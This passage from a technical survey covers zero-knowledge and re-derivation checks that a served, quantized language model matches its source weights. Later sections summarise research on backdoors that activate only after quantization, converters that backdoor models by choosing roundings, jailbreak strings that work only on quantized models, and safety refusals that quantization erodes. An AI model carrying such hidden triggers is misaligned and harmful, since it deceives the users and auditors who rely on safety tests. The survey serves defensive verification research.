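The floating-point prover was too slow to run on whole projections, so Yoon and colleagues timed it on eight output columns of each and scaled the times up in proportion. They measured the integer prover's times in full. By this estimate, proving in floating point takes about 1,280 times as long as proving in integers, and all 48 blocks would take about 67 days. The floating-point prover also used 73 to 139 times as much memory.

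The extrapolation probably overstates the time somewhat, because it multiplies any fixed start-up time. A straight line through the two floating-point measurements suggests that this start-up time is about five seconds per proof. If only the remaining time is scaled up, the estimate falls to about 26 hours, which is still nearly a thousand times as long as the integer proof.

For only eight columns, the integer prover was just 17 to 31 times as fast. Much of its advantage on full projections comes from using random numbers to check a matrix product as a whole. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, explain that this check fails in floating point because of rounding. Suppose one entry of a product is 256 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 257, which BF16 rounds to 256. If the random number is 3, the check compares 256 × 3 = 768 with 256 ×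 3 + 1 × 3 = 771, which BF16 rounds to 772, so it rejects a correctly computed result. A floating-point prover therefore has to check each multiplication and addition separately, and the seven projections contain about 275 million of each.

The two provers also differ in more than their number formats. Yoon and colleagues made a cleaner comparison on a smaller task, computing a score that suggests whether a text was in a model's training data. They wrote the same program in F32 and in fixed point and ran both in one zero-knowledge virtual machine. For a text of 4,096 tokens, the F32 version took 91 seconds to prove and the fixed-point version took 33, with about 25 seconds of fixed overhead in each. The F32 version executed 19 times as many instructions, mostly because it computed each logarithm in software instead of looking it up.

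### The order of additions on a GPU

Proving that each addition is correct isn't enough, because the rounded total also depends on the order of the additions. A GPU divides a long sum among many threads and then combines their partial sums, and the resulting order varies between GPUs.

A kernel is a program that carries out an operation on a GPU. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes several reasons why correct kernels give different results. Kernels from different manufacturers split sums differently, and some fuse several operations into one, which removes intermediate roundings. In some kernels, threads add to a shared total as soon as they finish, so even two runs on the same GPU can differ.

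A proof that ends with one particular checkpoint therefore has to fix the kernels and the order of additions. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put these in a training specification, along with the GPU model, the version of the attention kernel, and the order in which values from different GPUs are added. Specifying only the number format would not be enough, because Nvidia's, AMD's and Intel's processors differ in how their matrix units order additions, round, and handle very small numbers. Each would currently need its own circuit.

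### Committing to a run and checking parts of it

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving a BF16 training run without proving every operation. Their example is a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

1. Before training, the trainer publishes commitments to the specification, the dataset and the initial weights. The specification itself stays secret.
2. At every step, the GPUs compute Merkle roots of six tensors in each layer, such as its input and output, and add them to a chain of hashes. An auditor's device also hashes the traffic between servers, so that the trainer can't invent a consistent record of a run that never happened.
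3. The auditor freezes the chain and only then picks steps, tensors and individual entries at random.
4. The trainer loads the stored weights for a chosen step, repeats it on GPUs, and passes the values to a zero-knowledge virtual machine. The virtual machine checks that they match the Merkle roots and recomputes the chosen entries.

The virtual machine has built-in circuits for BF16 and F32 operations, so it doesn't have to emulate them with integer instructions. One entry of a typical matrix product in this model takes 16,384 pairs of multiplications and additions. Each pair takes about 90 constraints, for a total of about 1.5 million. The trainer's GPUs do everything else outside the proof.

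Storage is manageable. One copy of the weights takes 810 GB, so storing a copy for each of the last 100 steps takes 81 TB. To answer questions about older steps, the trainer has to keep more copies or exactly rerun part of training from a saved checkpoint.

Only some of the figures in the proposal are measurements:

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from fixing kernels and order | 1.6%, 3.9% and 8.2% for sequences of 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens | Measured on a 7B model with eight H100 GPUs |
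| Slowdown from hashing | 0.5–1.5% | Target for an optimized kernel |
| Constraints per multiplication and addition | About 90 | Estimate, with a range of 50–150 |
| Proof of one full step with sampled entries | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs, or about $14,000 | Estimate from an assumed proving speed |
| Working prototype | About 36 months | Target |

The measured slowdown is encouraging, because Yao and colleagues had objected that a fixed schedule sacrifices speed. Most of the slowdown comes from the backward pass of attention, and it grows with sequence length. But the test split the model across GPUs in only one way. Large runs often also divide individual matrices among the GPUs in a server, where the existing ways of fixing the order reduce communication bandwidth by 64% to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest writing a special kernel for this case.

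The proof is the least certain part of the protocol. Nobody has yet proved the backward pass of a transformer with even a million weights in native floating point, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that a fundamental obstacle to doing so would force them to redesign the protocol.

### What random checks can miss

As with sampled blocks of a served file, the probability of missing every error is about (1 − f)^k, where f is the fraction of a tensor's entries that are wrong and k is the number of entries the auditor checks. The proposal uses k = 4,605. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the probability of a miss is about 10⁻²⁰. It rises to 1% if 0.1% are wrong and to 63% if 0.01% are wrong. A layer's output in the example has about 34 million entries, so if only one is wrong, the chance of finding it is about 1 in 7,300.

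These probabilities apply only to a tensor the auditor has chosen to check. For a run of 100,000 steps, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest ten checks of a full step and 10,600 smaller ones, each covering at most six layers of one step. If a trainer tampers with the weights in a single step, the chance that a full check covers that step is 1 in 10,000, and the smaller checks don't add much. Tampering with one step could be enough to insert a backdoor, which may require changing only a few weights.

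Hardware errors could also cause an honest trainer to occasionally fail a check. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect between 100 and 1,000 undetected bit errors in a run of this size. A dishonest trainer could pass off deliberate changes as hardware errors, and no statistical test can yet reliably tell the two apart.

Sampling works much better against large deviations, which the proposal is mainly designed to catch because it is meant to enforce rules on how much computation or data a developer uses. If a trainer secretly used twice the declared amount of data, half of the steps would contain undeclared examples, and seven random checks would have a 99% chance of exposing this.

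### Accepting a band of results

A verifier can accept every result that a GPU might produce when it runs the computation correctly, instead of fixing the order of additions. TAO does this for inference with public models. The model's owner commits to the weights and the sequence of operations, and publishes a tolerance for each operation based on how much its results varied across four types of GPU. A provider then runs the model on any hardware and posts a hash of the output.

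Anyone can repeat the computation and dispute a result outside the tolerance. The provider divides the computation into parts and commits to the values at their boundaries, and the challenger identifies the first part whose output is too far off. They repeat this on that part until one operation remains. With 1,000 operations and ten parts per round, that takes three rounds. The last operation is then either checked against a worst-case limit on rounding error or sent to a committee, which recomputes it and votes using the published tolerances.

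For transformers, the published tolerances were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the worst-case limits. Yao and colleagues tried to change models' outputs with small errors designed to stay within the allowed error. None of the attacks succeeded against the published tolerances, but up to 2.4% succeeded on Qwen3-8B against the worst-case limits. TAO added only 0.3% to that model's response time, because it requires no proof when nobody disputes the result.

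This speed depends on an honest majority in the committee and on someone having the weights and enough hardware to repeat the computation, so TAO doesn't suit secret weights. Its tests covered errors within a single inference, but not the build-up of small changes over many training steps.

### From a proved BF16 checkpoint to the quantizer

An exact floating-point proof of training would end with a commitment to the BF16 checkpoint, which is byte for byte the input to the conversion. If the weights are public, a verifier can compute the commitment from the downloaded checkpoint, convert the same weights, and compare the result with the served file. If the weights are secret, the proof of conversion can use the same commitment. The hash function that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues chose for the weights suits this use because they estimate that it needs 75 constraints per hashing step, compared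 with 7,500 for SHA-256. The prover would not need to round a fixed-point version to BF16 or show that two separate runs ended close together.

Some casts could remain, because many trainers keep a more precise F32 copy of the weights and save a BF16 version at the end. The developer then also has to prove the cast from F32 to BF16.

A bigger gap is that the proposal covers only pre-training for dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, or the reinforcement learning that usually follows pre-training. For most chat models, the proved checkpoint would therefore come from an earlier stage of training than the checkpoint that goes into the quantizer.

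A trainer who proved only that relative errors were small, or had each step checked within a tolerance as in TAO, could also commit to the exact BF16 bytes. The quantizer could still start from those bytes, but the trainer could have chosen them from many versions that would have passed.

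## Serving the integer model that the proof describes

A developer can also remove the mismatch by changing the server to run an integer model, a version of the language model that uses only integer operations and a fixed rule for every rounding. Its output for a given prompt is the same on every GPU and for any order of additions, so a prover can describe it exactly without the enormous amount of computation needed to prove floating-point arithmetic.

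Proving an integer version of the model works only if the server runs that version too. If the server runs the BF16 original instead, the two will eventually pick different tokens. Song points out that this happens on long texts and wherever two candidate tokens are nearly tied, and that an honest provider then can't produce a proof.

### Sable's number formats

Solberg's Sable defines an integer function for three Qwen models with 30 to 33 billion weights each. The residual stream, the vector that each transformer layer reads and adds its output to, consists of 24-bit integers. For Qwen2.5-32B, an integer value of 1 represents 1/1,024, so an activation of 3.7 becomes 3,789.

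Matrix products take 8-bit inputs, so the server first scales each row of activations down by a power of two. With a divisor of 256, for example, 3,789 becomes 15. The weights are also 8-bit codes, with one power-of-two scale for each output column.

Suppose a row has the codes 15 and −2, in steps of 1/4, and a weight column has the codes 40 and 7, in steps of 1/256. The server computes 15 × 40 − 2 × 7 = 586 and then multiplies by both scales, which gives 586/1,024, or about 0.57. Because neither scale changes within the sum, the server can add all the integer products before scaling, in any order, and round only once.

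Exponentials, reciprocals and other nonlinear functions come from tables. Solberg computes the entries in double precision, then recalculates to 60 digits any that fall very close to a rounding boundary, so every computer produces the same tables. Sampling also follows integer rules, and its random numbers are derived from a value the client supplies. As a side effect, the server can never sample a token whose probability is less than about 1/8,192 of the most likely token's.

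### A normalization that wraps around

Arithmetic in Sable's field wraps around at 2,130,706,433. Solberg shows how a prover could exploit this in normalization, where the server divides a row by a measure of its overall size. The prover writes the row's sum of squares as a number between 16,384 and 65,535 times a power of four and looks up that number's inverse square root.

If the sum of squares is 130,050, an honest prover writes it as 32,512 × 4 with a remainder of 2. A dishonest prover could instead multiply 130,050 by 16,384. The product, 2,130,739,200, wraps around to 32,767, which is in the permitted range. The proof would then use about 2 as the sum of squares, and the next layer would receive values about 255 times too large.

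Sable prevents this with one more lookup, which checks that a number is below 65,536 before the prover may multiply it. Solberg forged such a proof to test the check. The verifier rejected the forgery but accepted it after he removed the check from both programs.

### Speed and accuracy

Solberg measured proving times on a single RTX PRO 6000 GPU and compared each integer model with its BF16 original on Wikipedia text. The greedy token is the one to which a model assigns the highest probability.

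| Model | Time to prove 4,096 tokens | Positions with the same greedy token | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s | 86.3% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 121.8 s | 82.4% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 84.7 s | 88.7% | 1.9% |

Proving the tokens takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the integer model on Solberg's own server. Proving costs 6.4 cents for Qwen2.5-32B at public GPU prices. But the proof is 135 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check, so it suits an auditor better than an ordinary user.

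The integer model is practical to serve. With one request at a time, it generated 27.5 tokens per second, compared with 25.3 for an 8-bit floating-point (FP8) version and 21.0 for BF16. With 32 requests at once, it generated tokens at 79% of the FP8 version's speed and took 2.7 times as long to process the prompts. Solberg attributes part of the difference to less optimized GPU code.

The loss of accuracy is more serious. At 86.3% agreement, about one token in seven differs, so most long answers will diverge from the original model's. Many differences are harmless changes of wording. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the integer versions of Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 1.4 and 1.6 percentage points below BF16. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they scored 1.7 and 1.4 points below.

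But models with similar scores can still behave differently. On GSM8K, the integer version of Qwen3-32B began 527 of its 1,319 answers in a step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the BF16 model. Solberg found that answers in this style were less often correct, which explains most of the integer model's drop in score.

The function is also undefined for inputs that push an intermediate value outside its permitted range, and the server has to refuse those requests. No value left its range in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 sequences designed to cause problems, but someone who knows the weights could search for an input that makes this happen.

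### Which numbers need the most precision

In an integer model, the precision of the activations matters more than that of the weights, whereas people quantizing a model for ordinary serving mostly worry about the weights. Yoon and colleagues tested nine language models with different precisions for weights, activations and lookup tables, and found that accuracy depended much more on the activations than on the weights.

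*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) describes an extreme case in a system that commits to a whole inference and then proves a random selection of its parts. In early experiments with the small model TinyLlama, the quantization software reduced the residual stream to 12 bits, and the model produced nonsense. Raising the residual stream to about 24 bits fixed the problem without changing the nominal precision of the inputs to matrix products. The repaired model picked the same token as the floating-point version at about 85% of 334,705 positions.

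The residual stream needs so many bits because it has to hold both large and small values. If its largest value is 1,000, the values that 12-bit integers can represent are about 0.5 apart. If a layer adds 0.1, the addition can round to zero, as a small update can in fixed-point training. With 24 bits, the values are about 0.0001 apart.

Lookup tables can reduce accuracy as much as low-precision activations do. Yoon and colleagues found that in several large models the main problem was the table of inverse square roots for RMSNorm, the normalization step in most current language models. Increasing the precision of this table alone restored accuracy almost to its original level.

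This can happen with an evenly spaced table. Suppose the table covers inputs from 0 to 1,000 with 2¹⁶ entries, spaced about 0.015 apart. For an input of 0.01, the nearest nonzero entry gives an inverse square root of 8.1 instead of 10, so every value in the row comes out 19% too small. With 2²⁴ entries, the error is less than 0.1%. Sable keeps the error below 0.01% with only 49,152 entries because it first factors a power of four out of each input, which brings all inputs into the same range, but the prover must also show that the power of four is correct.

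Lower precision doesn't always make a proof much faster. In Sable, for example, a range check takes one lookup whether the range has 8 bits or 24. Yoon and colleagues found that reducing the number of bits often saved less proving time than expected, so they recommend choosing the precision separately for each operation. But extra bits in attention can slow proofs considerably. Solberg traces about a third of Qwen2.5-32B's perplexity gap to the 8-bit numbers used there, and estimates that 12-bit numbers would make proofs for Qwen3-32B 39% slower at 4,096 tokens and 78% slower at 16,384.

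Yoon and colleagues' accuracy results may be slightly optimistic, because their simulation keeps some steps, such as the computation of attention scores, in floating point. Lim and Yong's check of each normalization accepts a range of results, and they haven't shown that every result in the range leads to the same tokens. Sable's constraints, by contrast, allow only one value at each step.

### From the BF16 checkpoint to the integer model

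The BF16 checkpoint "plays no role" in what Sable proves, as Solberg puts it. A separate program converts the checkpoint, in four main steps:

1. It rotates the residual stream with a random matrix generated from a public seed, and adjusts the weights to compensate. This spreads unusually large activations over many positions. In two dimensions, for example, rotating (8, 0) by 45 degrees gives (5.7, 5.7), which fits a finer scale.
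2. It multiplies the normalization weights into the neighbouring matrices and rounds all weights to 8 bits.
3. It runs the model on 1,024 tokens of English technical text and sets the remaining scales from the largest values it finds.
4. It runs every token in the vocabulary as a one-token prompt and widens any range that turns out to be too narrow.

If the checkpoint is public, a verifier can rerun the program, which takes less than four minutes on one GPU for Qwen2.5-32B. Two runs gave identical results, but the program uses floating point, and Solberg warns that other hardware could round rare ties differently. Re-deriving a GGUF file has the same problem, and a record of the build environment would help in both cases.

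The verifier needs two published values, a commitment to the weights and a hash of all the scales and tables. A server that could supply its own hash could also choose its own tables, so the verifier must either get both values from a source it trusts or recompute them.

If the weights are secret, the developer would have to rewrite the conversion program in exact integers and include it in the proof. Proving the rounding would be the easy part, taking roughly two to three minutes for Qwen2.5-32B at the speeds Solberg measured, assuming about six lookups per weight as in the earlier estimate for 8-bit quantization. A prover can check the rotation with a random vector, like any other matrix product, but the rotated weights need wider integers and therefore more lookups.

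Proving the calibration would take longer. The 1,024 tokens of text are a quarter of the length that Sable proves in 92.5 seconds, but proving a run over the vocabulary's tokens, of which there are about 152,000, would take roughly an hour, and the program has to repeat that run until no range changes. The calibration also runs before the scales are final, so the developer would need a second, more precise integer model for it.

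It would be risky to skip this part and accept whatever scales the converter chose. An early version of Solberg's program chose scales that left the attention keys in most layers of the Qwen3 models with about two useful bits out of eight. Better scales raised the MMLU scores by 2.6 and 3.0 percentage points without changing the proof's size or the compute it requires. A dishonest converter could presumably choose scales that do more damage than an honest mistake.

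Another reason Sable isn't ready for secret weights is that each proof reveals a little about the committed weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to recover all of them.

### What FlashProve commits to

Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. The company's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains the purpose, which is to let a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Like Sable, FlashProve replaces the model with an integer function whose nonlinear steps use tables.

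Anthropic started from a third party's 4-bit release of Llama 4 Maverick, so the proof does not cover two conversions, the one from Meta's weights to the 4-bit release and the one from that release to the integer function. The proof therefore does not connect the commitment to Meta's original weights.

Solberg reports that FlashProve's greedy token differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. These figures include the effects of both conversions. They are lower than Sable's, but the models and texts differ. Anthropic didn't run any task benchmarks.

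A client could try to check both conversions by repeating them from Meta's weights and comparing the results with the commitment. With Sable, anyone who has the integer weights can recompute the commitment. FlashProve's commitment includes random values to hide the weights, so the client would need those values too. The provider could safely publish them for an open model like Maverick. For a secret model, the provider would have to prove both conversions in zero knowledge.

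Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that a single commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. Spread over that many requests, a proof of conversion would add little computation to each, even if it took many hours. Pogorelec also mentions that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code all describe the same system. Anyone proving a conversion to the integer function would first have to establish which version of the function the code implements.

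The missing link matters for at least one of the uses Anthropic has in mind. According to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026), regulators could use such proofs to ensure that companies serve only approved models. If a regulator tested and approved the 16-bit model, a FlashProve proof wouldn't show that the company is serving that model. The regulator would have to test the integer model or require evidence of both conversions.

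### Why ordinary low-bit servers run something else

A GGUF file contains mostly integer codes, but the inference program still does much of its work in floating point. When llama.cpp runs a Q8_0 file on a CPU, it rounds the activations to 8-bit integers in blocks of 32 and multiplies them by the weight codes. It then multiplies each block's sum by the block's weight and activation scales and adds the results in 32-bit floating point. With 4,096 inputs, each output is a sum of 128 such results, and the order of addition depends on the processor. The residual stream, normalization and softmax are also in floating point.

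Sable's method of adding first and scaling later doesn't work with the block scales. If two blocks have integer sums of 500 and 700, with combined scales of 0.1 and 0.03, the output is 50 + 21 = 71. Adding 500 and 700 first would lose the separate sums, which each need their own scale. Sable can add first because it uses a single scale for a whole column of weights, a much coarser format than Q8_0.

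Someone could still define an exact integer model for an existing GGUF file. An F16 scale is an integer times a power of two, so a server could add the block results exactly in sufficiently wide integers and round once at the end. The rest of the model would need integer rules like Sable's. This would be slower, but the integer model would use the weights in the served file unchanged, so a proof of conversion or a successful re-derivation would apply directly to that model.

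FP8 servers are further from an integer model. Their weights, and usually their activations, are 8-bit floating-point numbers, and the GPU adds the products in floating point. This preserves more accuracy. Solberg measured 0.7% higher perplexity for an FP8 version of Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 8.3% for the integer model. A provider who wants exact proofs therefore currently has to accept a worse model.

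Song's FlashProve-Next lets providers keep their floating-point servers. It proves a random sample of the computation and accepts results within a rounding tolerance. This makes the guarantee much weaker. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every response and still pass.

### Training that ends in the served format

The developer can also prepare the model for low-bit weights during training, which is called quantization-aware training. The trainer keeps a precise copy of each weight but rounds it before every use, so the model learns to work with rounded weights. With a scale of 0.1, a stored weight of 0.137 acts as 0.1. If the next update raises it to 0.152, the weight acts as 0.2. Rounding has no useful slope, so the trainer computes the gradient at the rounded weight and applies it to the stored one.

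Google used this method for the versions of Gemma 3 it released in April 2025. It trained them for about 5,000 more steps, with the original model's predictions as targets, and reported that this reduced the increase in perplexity from Q4_0 quantization by 54%. Google published both the Q4_0 files and the unquantized weights from this training. A final conversion from the weights to the files therefore remains, but it is simple because Q4_0 doesn't search for a scale.

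Other developers have released the low-bit weights as the main checkpoint. In August 2025, OpenAI released its gpt-oss models with over 90% of their weights in MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format in which 32 weights share a power-of-two scale. OpenAI used this format during post-training, when a model learns to follow instructions and reason. In November 2025, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, which it had trained in a similar way with 4-bit integer weights. Moonshot ran its published benchmarks on the 4-bit model, so the scores apply to the weights that users download.

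For these models, the developer has already made the choices a separate converter would otherwise make, including the scales and any calibration. Converting gpt-oss to GGUF can be lossless because GGUF supports MXFP4. A converter only has to rearrange the codes and scales, and a verifier can reverse the rearrangement and compare the hashes. This no longer works if someone fine-tunes the model in BF16 and then quantizes it again.

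Quantization-aware training makes the proof of training larger, because the proof has to cover rounding each weight at every step, whereas a separate conversion rounds it only once. By the earlier estimates, rounding 7 billion weights to 4 bits would take about half a minute to prove, so 5,000 steps would add almost two days. That is probably a small part of the total proving time, since each step also includes a forward and a backward pass. The proof also has to track the higher-precision copy of the weights from step to step, even though the developer may never publish it.

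Kimi K2 Thinking and gpt-oss have native 4-bit weights, but servers usually combine these with 16-bit floating-point activations. The server's arithmetic is therefore not exact, and a proof about an integer version of either model would describe a different computation from the one the server runs.

To remove that difference too, the developer could train with the integer function the server will run, including its 8-bit activations and lookup tables. The trained weights would then need no conversion, and the model might recover some of the accuracy that Sable loses by converting a finished checkpoint. The backward pass would still need its own rounding rules and finer units, so that updates too small for the served format can accumulate.

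## What a correct conversion does not guarantee

If a verifier repeats a conversion and every byte matches, the served file came from the source weights by the stated procedure. The served model can still behave differently from the source model. The difference may be an accidental result of rounding, or someone may have planned it before the conversion began.

### Different checkpoints, the same served file

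In 4-bit quantization with a block scale of 0.125, every weight between 0.3125 and 0.4375 gets the code 3. About 64 different BF16 numbers lie in that range, and no one can tell from the code alone which of them the checkpoint contained. Across billions of weights, this means a huge number of different checkpoints convert to the same served file.

These checkpoints can behave differently before quantization. Suppose a toy model declines a request when the sum of three weights is positive and complies otherwise.

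| Checkpoint | Weights | Sum at full precision | Codes | Sum after quantization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.43, 0.43, −0.82 | 0.04 (declines) | 3, 3, −7 | −0.125 (complies) |
| B | 0.35, 0.35, −0.85 | −0.15 (complies) | 3, 3, −7 | −0.125 (complies) |

Checkpoint A declines when tested at full precision, but after an honest conversion it is the same model as B and complies. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that a safety test of the full-precision model doesn't certify how the quantized one behaves.

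### Checkpoints built to change when quantized

In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker can prepare a model that looks harmless at full precision but behaves harmfully once quantized to a GGUF format. Earlier attacks had worked only on simpler rounding methods. They tested the attack on three popular language models in nine GGUF formats. The gap between the full-precision and quantized models was 88.7% for writing insecure code, 85.0% for inserting content of the attacker's choice, and 30.1% for refusing harmless requests. Zhan, Egashira and colleagues have since extended such attacks to more advanced quantization methods.

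The person who quantizes such a model may know nothing about the attack. The quantized file passes re-derivation, hardware attestation and even a zero-knowledge proof of the whole scale search, because it is the output of the stated procedure. Liu and Tsai write "Nothing" next to malicious source weights in a table of what re-derivation gives a verifier.

The checks narrow down who could be responsible for a problem. If the conversion was faithful, and the recipe, calibration input and chat template are harmless, the problem must have been in the source weights. A user then has to decide whether to trust whoever released those weights. A signature from a known developer gives more reason for trust than one from an anonymous account that uploaded a fine-tuned copy.

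### When the converter chooses the rounding

In *Rounding Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues describe how a converter can backdoor a model whose source weights are clean by choosing whether certain weights round up or down. The attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time in most cases and hardly affected accuracy. In *LLMQuA*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed a version for large language models and called for integrity checks on quantization.

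Exact checks catch this attack. With a scale of 0.125, a weight of 0.41 is 3.28 steps, so its code should be 3. If the converter writes 4, correctly redoing the conversion will produce a different file, and no valid proof can show that every code is the nearest one. A proof that only limits the error to 0.1 would still succeed, because 4 restores 0.5, which is off by 0.09.

A converter could also falsely claim that a custom quantizer produced the changed codes, since legitimate methods such as GPTQ don't always choose the nearest code either. The verifier would then have to check that quantizer's whole procedure.

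### Repaired files

Researchers have developed several defences against checkpoints that turn harmful when quantized. Each changes either the weights or the conversion, so the repaired file no longer matches a standard conversion of the released checkpoint.

QuantGuard, the method in *Breaking the Rounding Trap*, changes the source weights before quantization without changing the quantizer. QVec, from *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026), also corrects the weights before deployment. In an attacked version of the small model Gemma-2B, the attacker's keyword appeared in 92.9% of answers after 8-bit quantization. QVec reduced this rate to 0.07%, while adding random noise to the weights, a much simpler defence, reduced it to 2.7%.

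Other defences change the quantizer. Li, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Nearest is Not Dearest*, round some weights away from the nearest code to disrupt a backdoor. *Q-realign* (2026) uses the quantization step to restore safety behaviour that a model lost in fine-tuning. *ReQOR* (2026) repairs the model after quantization, using the full-precision version as a reference. Its defender has no examples of the attack and has to choose the method's settings without seeing whether they stop it.

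| Where the repair happens | What the converter has to state and prove |
|---|---|
| Before quantization (QuantGuard, QVec) | The repair of the source weights, then a standard conversion of the result |
| During quantization (Li and colleagues, Q-realign) | A conversion with a modified quantizer, including any data it uses |
| After quantization (ReQOR) | A standard conversion, then the repair of its output |

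Files from Li and colleagues' defence and Chen and colleagues' attack both contain codes that aren't the nearest ones, so they look much alike to a verifier who knows only the standard procedure. The verifier can tell them apart only if the defender publishes the modified procedure and its inputs. Repeating that procedure shows that the defender carried it out, but somebody still has to test whether the defence worked.

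### Faithful files that do not work

Quantization can also ruin a model without any attacker. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, tested 305 downloadable versions of models that can write code, all from the official library of Ollama, a popular program built on llama.cpp. Seven of them solved at most 6 of 164 programming tasks, although higher-precision versions of the same models worked. All seven were low-bit versions of models with at most four billion weights, and none of them crashed. When asked for a function that returns the length of a string, one wrote a sensible introduction, the function's first line and a description, then stopped before writing the rest of the code.

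Patodiya rebuilt five of these files from the original checkpoints without an importance matrix, and every tensor matched, so none of the five was corrupted. One match required an older recipe, because the current release of llama.cpp stores 32 of that model's tensors in a different format. The first version of the study had called the five files defective conversions because another publisher's files at the same precision worked, but that publisher had used an importance matrix.

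Patodiya then added an importance matrix and changed nothing else. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, whose 4-bit version solved 132 tasks.

| Format | Tasks solved by the published file | Tasks solved with an importance matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Q2_K | 0 | 106–113 |
| Q3_K_S | 0 | 13–30 |
| Q3_K_M | 0 | 76–89 |
| Q3_K_L | 0 | 80–86 |

The importance matrix helped most in the format with the fewest bits, and Patodiya could not explain why. The smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B kept working in all four formats without a matrix, so the recipe alone is not enough to predict which models will fail.

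Parts of a model file other than the weights can cause similar failures. Two files of another coding model came without a chat template, so Ollama used a generic one, and the models solved 16 and 18 tasks. After Patodiya supplied the right template, they solved 98 and 101. A conversion record would describe both files accurately, including the missing template.

Some losses are harder to notice. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that below 4 bits, models with up to about two billion weights can still write fluently, and even use rare words, but often can't define those words. Nearly all Q4_K_M files of models with at least one billion weights kept the ability to define them.

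A short screening test can find such failures quickly. Patodiya's has 15 tasks, takes about 30 seconds per file on a consumer GPU, and flagged all seven broken files. Exact re-derivation ruled out corruption and showed that the problem lay in the recipe.

### Fewer refusals at the same quality

A quantized model that still writes well may have become less safe. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared six models with up to about seven billion weights in several formats. In nine cases, text quality stayed within two percentage points of the baseline or improved, while the share of harmful requests the model refused fell by 12 to 68 points. The largest drop was in a GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, whose quality score rose by 8 points.

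| Format | Versions tested | Quality held but refusals fell sharply | Largest change in refusal rate, as labelled by an AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 points |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 points |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 points |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.4 points |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.8 points |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.4 points |

Quantization alone may not explain the striking contrast between the GGUF formats with four or more bits and the other two methods. The AWQ and GPTQ versions probably ran on different software from the GGUF files, and the models are small. Still, a developer who checked only the quality scores would have approved all nine.

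A correctly converted model can still be less resistant to attacks than the original checkpoint. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) found strings of text that, when added to a harmful request, made only the quantized versions of Qwen3-4B more likely to comply. The evidence is thin because the study covered one model family and its benchmarks used 300 samples.

The server can also alter a model's behaviour without changing its weights. While generating text, it stores attention data about earlier tokens in the KV cache, which it can quantize to save memory. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested this with 320 harmful prompts. Llama 3.1 8B refused 65.3% of them with a 16-bit cache, 65.0% with a 4-bit cache and 34.7% with a 2-bit cache. The served file was the same each time, so a proof of conversion would have been equally valid for all three.

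Totals like these can hide many individual changes. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral 7B's refusal rate fell only from 35.6% to 33.4% (114 prompts to 107). But the model complied with about 23 prompts it had previously refused and refused about 16 that it had not.

### How many questions an equivalence claim needs

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examines 1,707 published comparisons of compressed models with their originals. The typical share of questions that only one of the two models got right was about five times the typical difference in accuracy. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these they got different sets of questions right.

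This disagreement determines how many questions someone needs to show that two models are equally accurate. First they have to declare a margin, such as two percentage points. Then they test whether the true difference is smaller than the margin. Merely failing to find a difference isn't enough, because a small test will often miss one. Singh's formula for the number of questions is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × p / m²

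where p is the share of questions on which exactly one model is right and m is the margin. The two constants allow a 5% risk of wrongly declaring the models equivalent and give an 80% chance of success if their accuracies are truly equal. On MMLU, the test of general knowledge, p is typically 0.14, so a margin of two points takes 2,164 questions. A margin of one point takes four times as many.

Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original. None had a margin set in advance, and none came with the individual answers a reader would need to check the claim.

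Even a well-designed test of this kind applies only to questions like the ones in it. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) describes a medical system in which a quantized model makes a decision only if its confidence exceeds a threshold. The system sets the threshold so that at most 5% of these decisions differ from the BF16 model's. When the mix of cases changed, the rate rose to as much as 9.5%. A stricter version that controls the rate separately for each class of cases kept it below 4% but referred more cases elsewhere.

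An attacker can exploit the same limitation. A model that passes MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, may still write insecure code, because MMLU has no code-writing tasks.

### Certificates that hold for one arithmetic

For small networks, mathematical analysis can cover every input in a given range instead of a sample. PANDA, the system in *Certified but Private*, uses this approach to prove that a private classifier's answer can't change when its input changes slightly. It computes an upper limit on how far a wrong class's score can exceed the right one's for any input within the allowed distance. If that limit is zero or less, the answer stays the same. For networks with up to 2.9 million weights, the proofs took less than six minutes to produce and about 10 to 14 seconds to check.

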